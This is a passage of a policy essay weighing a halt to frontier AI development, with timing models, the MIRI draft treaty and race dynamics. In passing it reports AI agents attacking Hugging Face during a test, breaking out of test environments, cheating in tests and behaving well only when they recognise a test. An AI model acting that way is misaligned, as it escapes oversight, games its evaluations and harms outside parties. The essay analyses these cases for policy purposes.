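Expected value adds everyone's gains and losses together, but the people who decide to build superintelligence put other people's lives at risk as well as their own. Bengio calls AI risk an externality, a cost that a business imposes on others without paying for it. He gives the examples of fossil fuels and thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. A developer who weighs only its own possible gains and losses may accept a risk that the public would refuse.

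The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026) argues that American voters and their representatives should take power from companies that are running dangerous experiments on AI. It compares them to the passengers on an airliner hijacked on 11 September 2001, who voted before they tried to retake the cockpit.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that people may expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A pedestrian, for example, accepts some danger from other people's cars and benefits from ambulances and deliveries in return. This condition is more workable than always requiring the consent of everyone exposed, which would prevent anyone from driving past a pedestrian or flying over a house.

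AI companies would currently struggle to meet this condition. Their owners would get much of the profit if they succeeded, while people in countries with no influence over the companies would suffer the full effects of a catastrophe. Distributing the benefits more fairly might help. So might deciding about the risk internationally, since an American election could not give consent on behalf of Nigerians.

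But a halt also affects people without their agreement. Bostrom expects people who are old, ill, poor or unhappy to want superintelligence sooner than those who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A dying patient might consent to the risk and object to the halt. The need for consent therefore supports the claim that companies shouldn't decide alone, which is weaker than the claim that the work must stop. It gives some reason to prefer a halt only until someone makes a legitimate decision, and only if the halt leaves people free to decide later.

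### The value of waiting

Keeping the decision open can be valuable in itself. Suppose a successful superintelligence is worth 100 units, a world without one is worth 50, and a system ready for launch has a 30 percent chance of being fatally flawed and so worth 0. Launching it today has an expected value of 70, which is better than never launching.

Now suppose that a year's delay costs 1 unit but lets researchers find out for certain whether the system is flawed. There is a 70 percent chance that they will find it safe and launch it, for 99 units. Otherwise they will abandon it and keep the 50. Waiting is worth

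(0.7 × 99) + (0.3 × 50) = 84.3.

Someone who compared only the first two options would miss the best one. Waiting adds value because it normally leaves other choices open, while a launch closes them off. But if the researchers would learn nothing, or if their company would launch regardless of what they found, waiting would be worth 69.3, slightly less than launching now.

Real tests give weaker evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, a new system has one of seven equally likely levels of risk, ranging from 1 to 99 percent and averaging 50. The system's chance of failing a safety test equals its risk, so a system with a 20 percent risk fails 20 percent of the time. If developers run one test before making any improvements, a pass lowers the average risk to about 20 percent, and a failure raises it to about 80.

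The same test can barely distinguish between moderate levels of risk. Someone who thought a 10 percent risk and a 20 percent risk were equally likely before the test would put the chance of the lower one at only 53 percent after a pass. Bostrom concludes that developers should adopt a policy that responds to test results instead of fixing a launch date in advance. Such a policy is a kind of stopping rule, and it works only if those in charge will obey it and the system doesn't behave well just because it recognises the test.

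### How long a halt should last

Delay can also make a system safer, besides revealing how dangerous it is. A simple model shows when that is worth the cost. Let *p*(*t*) be the risk after a halt of *t* years, and let each year of delay cost a fraction *d* of the value of success. The best halt is the one that maximises

(1 − *p*(*t*)) × *V* × e^(−*dt*).

Suppose that the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by roughly a tenth each year, so *p*(*t*) = 0.2e^(−0.1*t*), and that delay costs about 1 percent a year. The results for several lengths of halt are as follows:

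| Length of halt | Risk at the end | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 0.800*V* |
| 5 years | 12.1% | 0.836*V* |
| 8 years | 9.0% | 0.840*V* |
| 10 years | 7.4% | 0.838*V* |
| 20 years | 2.7% | 0.797*V* |

The best halt lasts about eight years. A mistake of two or three years either way makes little difference, but a 20-year halt is slightly worse than no halt, even though it leaves a much lower risk.

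To find the best length exactly, compare the gain from waiting a little longer with the cost. The chance of success is 1 − *p*, and it grows at a proportional rate of −*p*′/(1 − *p*), where *p*′ is the rate at which the risk changes. Waiting pays until that rate has fallen to *d*. In this example −*p*′ equals 0.1*p*, so the halt should end when

0.1*p* / (1 − *p*) = *d*, or *p* = *d* / (0.1 + *d*).

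With *d* = 0.01, that happens when the risk reaches 9.1 percent, after 7.9 years.

If the risk of failure starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year during a halt, then even at the start, waiting raises the chance of success by only 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.8, or 2.5 percent a year. No halt is worthwhile if delay reduces the value of success by more than that each year. If the risk doesn't fall during the halt, delay reduces that value without improving the chance of success.

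How fast a temporary halt lowers the risk therefore matters as much as how high the risk is. Suppose delay reduces the benefits of AI by 1 percent a year. A halt then achieves nothing if the risk is 60 percent and never changes, but a halt of nearly two years is worthwhile if the risk is 5 percent and shrinks at a rate of 50 percent a year. A lower starting risk has to shrink faster to justify any delay. A 5 percent risk has to fall by about 19 percent of its current level each year, while a 50 percent risk has to fall by only about 1 percent.

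But faster safety progress doesn't always justify a longer halt. If the 20 percent risk fell at a rate of 5 percent a year, the best halt would last 3.6 years, because waiting would achieve little. At 50 percent a year, it would last 4.6 years, because the safety work would soon be done. Bostrom found the same pattern in his more detailed models, where the longest delays come from fairly slow but not negligible progress.

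### When a permanent ban is best

The timing model assumes that someone will eventually build superintelligence. If people can also decide never to build it, they have to compare the best halt with *W*, the value of a world without it. In the example, the best halt is worth 0.84*V*, so a permanent ban would be better still if a world without superintelligence were worth 0.9*V*.

This comparison matters most when the risk is high and will not fall. With a fixed 60 percent risk, building superintelligence is worth 0.4*V* in the first year and less in every later one, so a temporary halt is useless. A permanent ban is best if *W* exceeds 0.4*V*. A high risk can therefore justify a permanent ban but can't by itself justify a temporary halt. MIRI's leaders put the risk above 90 percent. At that level, a ban would be best even if a world without superintelligence were worth only slightly more than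 a tenth as much as success.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't want the ban to last forever. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky writes that he and Soares would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. He used to want AI as fast as possible, until he decided that alignment would not happen automatically. He says the choice is between rushing ahead and taking the time to do the job properly, not between now and never.

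Bostrom replies that their proposed treaty has no end date and that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to manage the eventual transition. In the model's terms, they think the risk is very high and will fall slowly until people are much better at the work. That may justify a very long halt, but only for someone who thinks each year of delay does very little harm.

### Whose time is passing

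People weigh the harm from delay differently. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* considers a risk that falls by 10 percent a year while humanity faces a 0.1 percent annual chance of extinction from other causes. If that chance is the only harm from delay, *d* is 0.001. By the formula above, developers should then wait until the risk is about 1 percent, which would take 30 years if it started at 20 percent.

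A person with 40 years left to live has roughly a 1 in 40 chance of dying in any given year, so *d* is 0.025, exactly the level at which delay stops being worthwhile. For the same superintelligence, with the same risk and the same safety progress, a 30-year halt is best for humanity, but this person is best off with no halt. The simple model's author likewise expects people who care mainly about their own survival to take larger risks than would be best for humanity.

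The first calculation leaves out everyone who will die of disease during those 30 years, and the second leaves out the person's grandchildren and any wish that humanity should continue. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that it assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and feared that people would still quote it in favour of acceleration. Another commenter defended the paper's viewpoint as one part of a fuller moral theory. That defence is reasonable, but it doesn't justify using the results as policy.

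Delay could also become less harmful. Bostrom imagines ordinary medicine cutting age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. People could then wait 50 years for a safer superintelligence with about the same risk of dying first as they face today in a wait of less than ten years. Someone who wants a long halt therefore has a good reason to support research on ageing.

### Building first and pausing later

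Bostrom concludes that, under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to develop the necessary capability quickly and then pause before using it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The reason is that researchers could then study the system that matters instead of guessing about it from weaker ones. He supposes that safety work would go very fast for the first few weeks or months, stay fast for about another year, and then slow as the easy problems ran out. A pause of months or a few years would capture most of the benefit. In some of his scenarios, speeding up development beforehand is even worthwhile, because it brings this productive period sooner.

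This plan depends on guesses about how safety research will go, and on somebody being able to hold a finished system safely. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, doubts that anyone could. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi (2026) quotes him as seeing a good chance that such a system, or the methods for building it, would be leaked or stolen during a delay. He also thinks that risk assessment at the laboratories may be too immature for them to notice when things start to go wrong.

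Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, therefore reverses Bostrom's order. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and oversight they would need to stop later. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which supports him on this point, because a plan to pause later doesn't help if the AI can already do its damage at that stage.

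Others reject Bostrom's whole approach. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, counts the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. He is 58, fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, and belongs to the existing population whose interests the paper is meant to serve. His reaction doesn't refute the calculation, but it illustrates that people may reasonably weigh a small chance of very long life against the loss of their remaining years quite differently than Bostrom does in his averages.

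### The fear that a halt would never end

The value of waiting depends on whether AI development can resume afterwards. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous author wolajacy (2026) doubts that it could. The author thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk, and attributes AI progress to steadily improving computer chips and enormous, self-reinforcing growth in investment. In the author's view, a pause would interrupt that growth, frighten investors, and probably bring on an AI winter, a long period with little funding or progress.

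In the timing model, the best eight-year halt is worth 0.84*V* if it ends on time, compared with 0.80*V* for building now. Suppose the halt might become permanent. If a world without superintelligence were worth nothing, a 5 percent chance of never resuming would cancel the halt's benefit. If that world were worth half as much as success, the chance would have to be about 12 percent. If it were worth more than 0.80*V*, even a permanent halt would be better than building now.

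wolajacy's argument is therefore strong against a halt with modest benefits, for someone who shares the author's low opinion of a world without superintelligence. It is much weaker if the risk is high and a halt would reduce it quickly. The prediction about investors is also uncertain. Chips would keep improving during an AI winter, as wolajacy accepts, so building a powerful system would gradually become cheaper, and a later generation could try again with less money. An AI winter of 20 years would be expensive, but it isn't the same as never.

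People who die before work resumes would miss the benefits of the greater safety. Yudkowsky and wolajacy both want superintelligence eventually, but they disagree about how much to sacrifice the present generation to improve the odds for later ones, and about the odds themselves.

### When partial safety makes things worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures may do harm if AI research isn't halted. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. At 4 feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so a friend who gives it to her may cause her to die rather than break an ankle.

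Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen. The authors have in mind one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, developers should not add safety measures. The authors present this as a puzzle because most people will find the conclusion absurd but may struggle to say which premise is false.

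Some invented numbers show how it could happen. Suppose that a failure this year would do 1 unit of damage, and that the figure grows by 20 percent a year. Without safety measures, there is a 50 percent chance in each year that the first failure will happen if it hasn't happened already. The expected damage is

0.5 / (1 − 1.2 × 0.5) = 1.25 units.

If safety measures cut the annual chance of failure to 20 percent, the expected damage rises to 0.2 / (1 − 1.2 × 0.8) = 5 units, because the failure will probably come later, when it can do more harm.

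The argument applies only to safety measures that help a system become powerful but still leave it certain to fail. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous. Checklists may have helped airlines fly bigger aircraft, which kill more people when they crash, but nearly everyone thinks air travel is worth it.

The most direct reply is that safety might improve fast enough to make failure unlikely. If the annual chance of failure in the example started at 20 percent and halved every year, there would be about a 65 percent chance that no failure ever happened, and the expected damage would fall to about 0.4 units. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve this quickly. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices, and each step towards perfection is harder than the last, whereas doing damage requires no precision. Even if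 powerful AI helped with safety, a brief period in which the danger grew faster than the safeguards could be disastrous.

These obstacles are serious, but they don't make failure certain. The reply requires only that the chance of failure falls faster than the possible damage grows. The possible damage may also be limited. The authors concede that once a fall would be fatal, falling from higher up is no worse, and that their argument would then apply only below that height. They answer that an AI might do worse than kill everyone, for example by torturing people indefinitely. Anyone who thinks extinction is the realistic worst case can hold that safety measures become purely beneficial once systems are powerful enough to cause it.

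Another reply is to reduce the harm a failure causes. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher, and she could also grab them if she fell. Similarly, a spending limit or an isolated network might make an AI agent more useful and also limit the harm when it misbehaves. Cappelen and colleagues accept that such measures could be a great idea, but they think that undoing the damage from a very powerful system would be even harder than preventing it.

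Other replies concern what happens after the first failure. In one example, terrorists plan to attack a village, a town and a city, and the police can stop only the attack on the village. Stopping it saves 2,000 people, even though the first successful attack will now be the larger one on the town. The authors agree about this case but answer that AI is different, because an early accident might frighten people into preventing a later one, and because systems that seem safe attract money that brings the final disaster closer. Hunt had similarly complained in Scientific American that safety work enables developers to build ever more powerful AI in the hope that someone will find a solution in time.

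In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, which gives some support to the idea that small failures teach people to be careful. But OpenAI resumed within weeks, and not all of its competitors stopped. Deliberately leaving systems unsafe in the hope of a useful accident would also harm people, and developers might ignore the lesson.

If the argument is sound, it supports limiting how high the climber can go more than it supports refusing her the chalk. If a rope stops her at 4 feet, chalk can't make her fall from higher. Similarly, if frontier training were halted, developers could make existing systems safer without making the first failure worse, so the third premise would no longer be true. It would become true again if the improvements persuaded people to end the halt before the remaining risk was low enough.

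## What a halt would consist of and how it could fail

A halt to frontier training would protect people only if developers really stopped and did not start again until the risk was lower. Step 5 of the argument is that people can carry out a halt and that it would leave them safer. Whether this is true depends on what stops, for how long, and what would end the halt.

### From a six-month pause to a draft treaty

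The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It proposed that the laboratories and independent experts use the time to write shared safety rules, and that governments impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a measure of a system's power. It also admitted that the reforms it wanted would take longer than six months. Half a year after the letter, MIT Technology Review (2023) noted that no pause had happened.

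In October 2025 the institute published a one-sentence statement asking for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The distinction makes little practical difference for now, because a rule that requires adequate safety measures prevents anyone from building superintelligence if nobody can show that it would be safe.

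A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty that would turn such a prohibition into rules inspectors could check (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

The best-known proposals of 2026 came from inside the industry and were milder. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research done by AI systems. They wanted these tools to exist before anyone had to use them, but did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

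Amodei wanted companies to start slowing down because, he argued in a September 2026 essay, capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). He called for a global slowdown and outside audits, according to *A roundtable on the rapid acceleration of AI* (Detrow, Kurtzleben and colleagues, 2026). The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had made a similar request about a week earlier, calling on the laboratories to agree immediately on a system for pacing their work (New York State Assembly, 2026).

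| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The end of the agreed period |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No fixed period | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| MIRI draft, November 2025 | Large training runs, and research towards superintelligence | Possibly decades | A long record of success in alignment research, controls on misuse, and a cautious, monitored project |
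| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | – | – |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Nothing outright, but frontier work would slow | – | – |

None of these proposals would halt AI research as a whole. The 2023 signatories said they did not want a pause on AI development in general. MIRI's draft comes closest to a general halt because it would end most research into making general-purpose AI more capable, but it makes exceptions for self-driving cars and other specialised systems. The objection that a halt would stop programs that read X-rays therefore does not apply to any of these proposals.

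### The treaty drafted at MIRI

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition of as many countries as possible. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a model. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the proposed maximum. People could keep using it, but nobody could train another model at that scale. Scher and colleagues say they chose a cautious number because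 nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

Inspectors can't see a training run from outside, so the limits depend on controlling the chips. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies can make them. The coalition would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones using sales records, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

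Some arithmetic shows what that limit achieves. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. At half that speed, 16 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in

10²⁴ / (16 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about four years. They would reach 10²² in only two weeks, so a small hidden group could easily break the rule about monitoring but would struggle to break the outright ban. If someone hid ten such groups and could make them work together efficiently, they would need about five months. This is why the treaty's designers insist on finding the chips that already exist and don't rely on owners to register them. They expect each superpower to suspect the other of hiding some.

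A limit on operations also becomes weaker as algorithms improve. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, which would be within the limit. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold.

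Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes their proposed treaty harder to verify. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid them here. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work, so governments could monitor it by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Anyone doing a medium-sized training run would have to use approved methods.

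The list of approved methods is a form of default deny, Ranum's policy of blocking anything nobody has approved. The research ban is closer to default permit. It would cover certain kinds of machine learning, and officials could add other approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, but a new approach would be legal until they added it. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would not hold up if somebody succeeded with an approach that needed much less computing power.

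To keep other countries from building superintelligence, the coalition would start with export controls on chips and the machines that make them. It could then use diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and finally "other means" of disrupting the work, a phrase vague enough to include sabotage or force.

### Stopping before the danger is clear

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a system will acquire dangerous abilities. This is their answer to the objection that today's systems have not killed everyone, so governments could wait for clearer signs of danger and halt then. METR's failure to get a reliable measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol supports their claim, because testers who can't establish what a finished model can do are unlikely to know what the next one will do.

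Stopping late would also be harder. While no dangerous model exists, governments only have to control training. Once one exists, anyone with a copy and enough chips could run it, so inspectors would also have to examine how people use their computers. If the model could do AI research, it might find algorithms that made the limits on computing useless. Meanwhile, chips would spread to more countries, and governments might build secret facilities.

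These are good reasons to stop some distance short of the danger, but they don't show how far short. The same reasoning would have supported a halt in 2023, and developers have since trained far more powerful models without a catastrophe. That doesn't show that the next models will be safe, but unpredictability alone doesn't show why developers should stop now. That argument needs other evidence, such as the agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026.

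### Why countries race

Amodei's rivals and colleagues have long said that they would slow down if others did. Hunt reports in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would favour a pause if other companies and countries joined. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced.

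Whether countries face the same dilemma depends on what they stand to lose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause and make it safe. A country that wins safely gets 1 point. A winner that paused keeps control of its system, but one that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control, in which case both countries lose *C* points.

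Suppose that the two countries are equally advanced, that a country gets nothing for losing safely, and that the more capable side usually wins. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. Under the paper's formulas, a country that races against a pausing rival wins 82 percent of the time. If losing control costs as much as winning gains, so that *C* is 1, racing against a pausing rival is worth

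0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1) ≈ 0.57 points.

The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| | Country B pauses | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A pauses** | A gets 0.50, B gets 0.50 | A gets 0.06, B gets 0.57 |
| **Country A races** | A gets 0.57, B gets 0.06 | A gets 0.28, B gets 0.28 |

A does better by racing than by pausing, whether B pauses (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against 0.06). B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 0.28 each, although each would get 0.50 if both paused.

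The dilemma disappears when losing control is bad enough. The next table gives one country's payoff for three values of *C*:

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 4, a country does best to pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races. Each government would keep to a moratorium if it could be sure the other would too, so inspections matter a great deal. When *C* is 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does. In this example, a mutual pause is in both countries' interest once *C* exceeds about 1.6, and pausing alone becomes worthwhile at about 8.9.

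These limits also depend on other conditions. If the loser still gets 0.3 points, because it shares in the new medicines or does not fear the winner, a mutual pause becomes worthwhile when *C* is only about 0.8. Doubling the paper's measure of uncertainty about the technology has a similar effect, because racing then adds less to a competitor's chance of winning.

A large lead can prevent a mutual pause. Suppose one country would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice, and *C* is 2. The leader does better by pausing even if its rival races. But if the leader pauses, the rival races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. If the loser were sure to get half the value of winning, the rival would pause too. A leading country that wants a moratorium therefore has a selfish reason to promise others a share of the benefits, provided they believe the promise.

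Roussel and colleagues show that a moratorium need not be against a country's interests, which usefully corrects the view that racing is always rational, but they don't show that the necessary conditions hold today. They think the opportunity for a moratorium is limited now but growing, and cite polls, the AI safety summits, and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. A government can fund a safety institute and still think that losing the race would be worse than a 15 percent risk of losing control.

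The model also assumes much of what step 5 has to establish, namely that a pause removes all the risk and that one country then builds superintelligence safely. The authors acknowledge that real governments make a series of decisions instead of one, face elections, and may have more than one rival. They expect a stable moratorium to be harder to achieve with more countries involved. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

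### The argument turned on the halt

The case for a halt begins with the many ways AI could go wrong. A halt could also go wrong in many ways, and nobody can list them all in advance. If that were enough to reject a plan, it would rule out both halting and continuing. Supporters of a halt therefore have to show that its failures would be less likely, less harmful or easier to correct than those of continuing research.

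A halt could stall safety research. Opponents of the 2023 letter argued that researchers learn to align AI by trying methods on real systems and correcting what fails, and that a pause would limit them to systems they could already manage fairly well. They pointed out that before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose systems to study, alignment research was mostly theory and small experiments, and little of it proved useful later.

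This objection is weaker against a halt that begins now, because existing models already misbehave in ways that nobody fully understands. Researchers could spend years studying agents that cheat in tests or attack the wrong targets. The objection still applies to failures that appear only in more capable systems, and to the details of MIRI's draft, which would stop safety researchers from training new large models and might stop them from trying an unapproved training method on a medium-sized one. Scher and colleagues want development to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system, which rules out building more capable systems to study them. They also call it an irresponsible gamble to rely on early human-level AI for alignment research, because such a system might not be good enough at it or might not be trustworthy.

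### A sudden jump when the halt ends

Chips would keep improving during a halt unless governments stopped work on them too. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar bought in graphics chips doubled about every two and a half years. If that continued, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year halt, and 256 times as much after a 20-year halt. Ending the halt all at once could then produce a leap in AI ability, with little time to notice and correct problems. Opponents of a pause consider such leaps the main source of catastrophic risk, so they think a pause could make AI more dangerous.

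Governments could avoid the leap by raising the limit gradually. Suppose that after ten years they doubled it every year. Because chips would continue to improve, the limit would take nearly seven years to catch up with what the same money could buy. Most companies would want a faster return, but no step would be larger than a doubling. The political difficulty would be keeping to the schedule while companies and voters pressed governments to go faster or to stop again. Under MIRI's draft, the coalition would know where the chips were, so it could control the return more easily than after a pause that didn't cover hardware.

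### Work that moves underground or abroad

A halt in a few countries could send the work to people who care less about safety. Companies might rent computers abroad, or design models that fall just under the legal limit. Researchers who disliked the rules could move to countries that offer them money and freedom.

MIRI's researchers agree that a halt in only some countries would fail, so they want a worldwide one. Frontier training is harder to hide than most illegal activity because it needs so many chips and so much electricity, but governments would still need to check on one another. Scher and colleagues think that with present technology, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. Devices built into the chips might later do some of this checking remotely.

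In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, says the technology to confidently verify that China had stopped does not exist. The two views are compatible, since inspectors in a Chinese data centre could check its chips, but someone would first have to persuade China to admit them and disclose all its data centres.

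A country could also leave the treaty openly. Scher and colleagues chose to let countries keep their chips under the draft, so one that left might be able to build a dangerous system quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could give everyone else a decade or more to respond, but it would deprive people of AI systems they use safely now. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between keeping the treaty and abandoning it to build superintelligence first.

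### A halt that never ends

Temporary bans sometimes become permanent. In 2011 Germany suspended some of its nuclear reactors for three months, and the suspension turned into a policy of closing them all. A halt to AI might also become permanent. If lifting it required developers to prove that a system was safe, they might never be able to, because a dangerous system might hide its intentions. People who opposed AI for other reasons, such as the loss of their jobs, would also have reason to keep the ban.

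Most of the firmer proposals are open to this objection. The superintelligence statement requires both scientific consensus and public support, so either scientists or the public could keep the ban in place indefinitely. MIRI's draft sets more specific conditions, such as a record of solving alignment problems over several years, but somebody would still have to decide when the record was good enough. Only the 2023 letter proposed a halt measured in months, and its sponsors admitted this was too short for the work they had in mind.

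Scher and colleagues reply that a treaty designed to last for decades can end early if leaders decide that less time is enough. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also prove too short. Governments could limit the danger of a permanent ban by letting the halt expire unless they voted to renew it every few years. This would prevent it from continuing through neglect, but not from continuing because people wanted it to. It could also end too soon. How much that matters depends on the value of a world without superintelligence, as in the earlier comparison of temporary and permanent halts.

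### Surveillance

At a New York Times conference in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and co-wrote *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). He would exempt narrow systems, such as voice models and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models and work on making them more secure. He said he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was necessary. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

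Who is right depends on how long the halt lasts and whether algorithms keep improving. At first inspectors could concentrate on large data centres, which would be no more intrusive than inspecting nuclear plants. But if the computing needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, they would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips to maintain the same control. A limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, about two after two, and less than one after three. Eventually a dangerous system might fit on a home computer, and Hodak's description would be accurate.

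A research ban is meant to prevent that, but it requires governments to watch people instead of machines. Interviewing tens of thousands of researchers involves far less surveillance than monitoring everyone, but it still gives officials the power to decide which ideas are legal. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the alternative is worse, because whoever first built an obedient superintelligence might have more power than any government in history, and fewer than ten people might control it.

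That is a strong reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who doubts it is coming would be giving up freedom to prevent a loss they don't expect. Even supporters of a halt have reason to keep the monitoring powers narrow and under international control, because an entrenched police state could outlast the danger that justified it.

### Lost momentum

A halt would also interrupt useful work. Schneider, Lambert and Sun, for example, discuss in *ModelTalk* the progress towards cancer cures that would be lost in an 18-month pause. Hendrycks's exemptions would preserve much specialised medical research. He also said that frontier companies other than Google have very few people working on health care, in some cases one or none, because they earn their money from coding. This weakens the companies' claim that a halt would sacrifice patients but doesn't disprove it, because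 doctors and biologists elsewhere also use general-purpose models and might benefit from better ones.

An orderly halt need not ruin companies, because they would keep some income if they could still sell what they had already built. But investors might leave if they had no idea when work would resume, as wolajacy fears. Published conditions for restarting would help them plan.

If governments imposed a badly designed pause and nothing seemed to improve, campaigners could also lose momentum, and voters might refuse to support a better pause later. MIRI's staged plan would reduce that risk by starting with openness and measures to build trust between countries, then adding restrictions as support grew. Governments could find problems with the inspections while the stakes were still fairly low. But the early stages would take time, and by MIRI's own account, chips would spread during that time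 and AI development might pass the point of danger without anyone noticing.

### What the US government has done and said

American officials have already restricted particular models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. These restrictions affected access to finished models and left the companies free to train new ones.

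President Trump has not supported a moratorium. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, he raised the possibility of more controls on AI development, according to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue*. Schneider and colleagues write that by September, when Amodei asked the industry to slow down, Trump was calling the campaign a conspiracy.

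A Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and would create an emergency power to shut systems down. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi notes that it would not require companies to reduce catastrophic risk below any particular level and would permanently override state laws. A Commerce Department official would enforce the act, so the shutdown power would have little effect if that official did not want to use it. Detrow and colleagues warned in September that Congress is often slow and that the midterm elections could change its membership. After the elections, Hendrycks said that voters' strong feelings about AI had made politicians in Washington willing to discuss a pause openly, and that he expected 2027 to be an interesting year for regulation.

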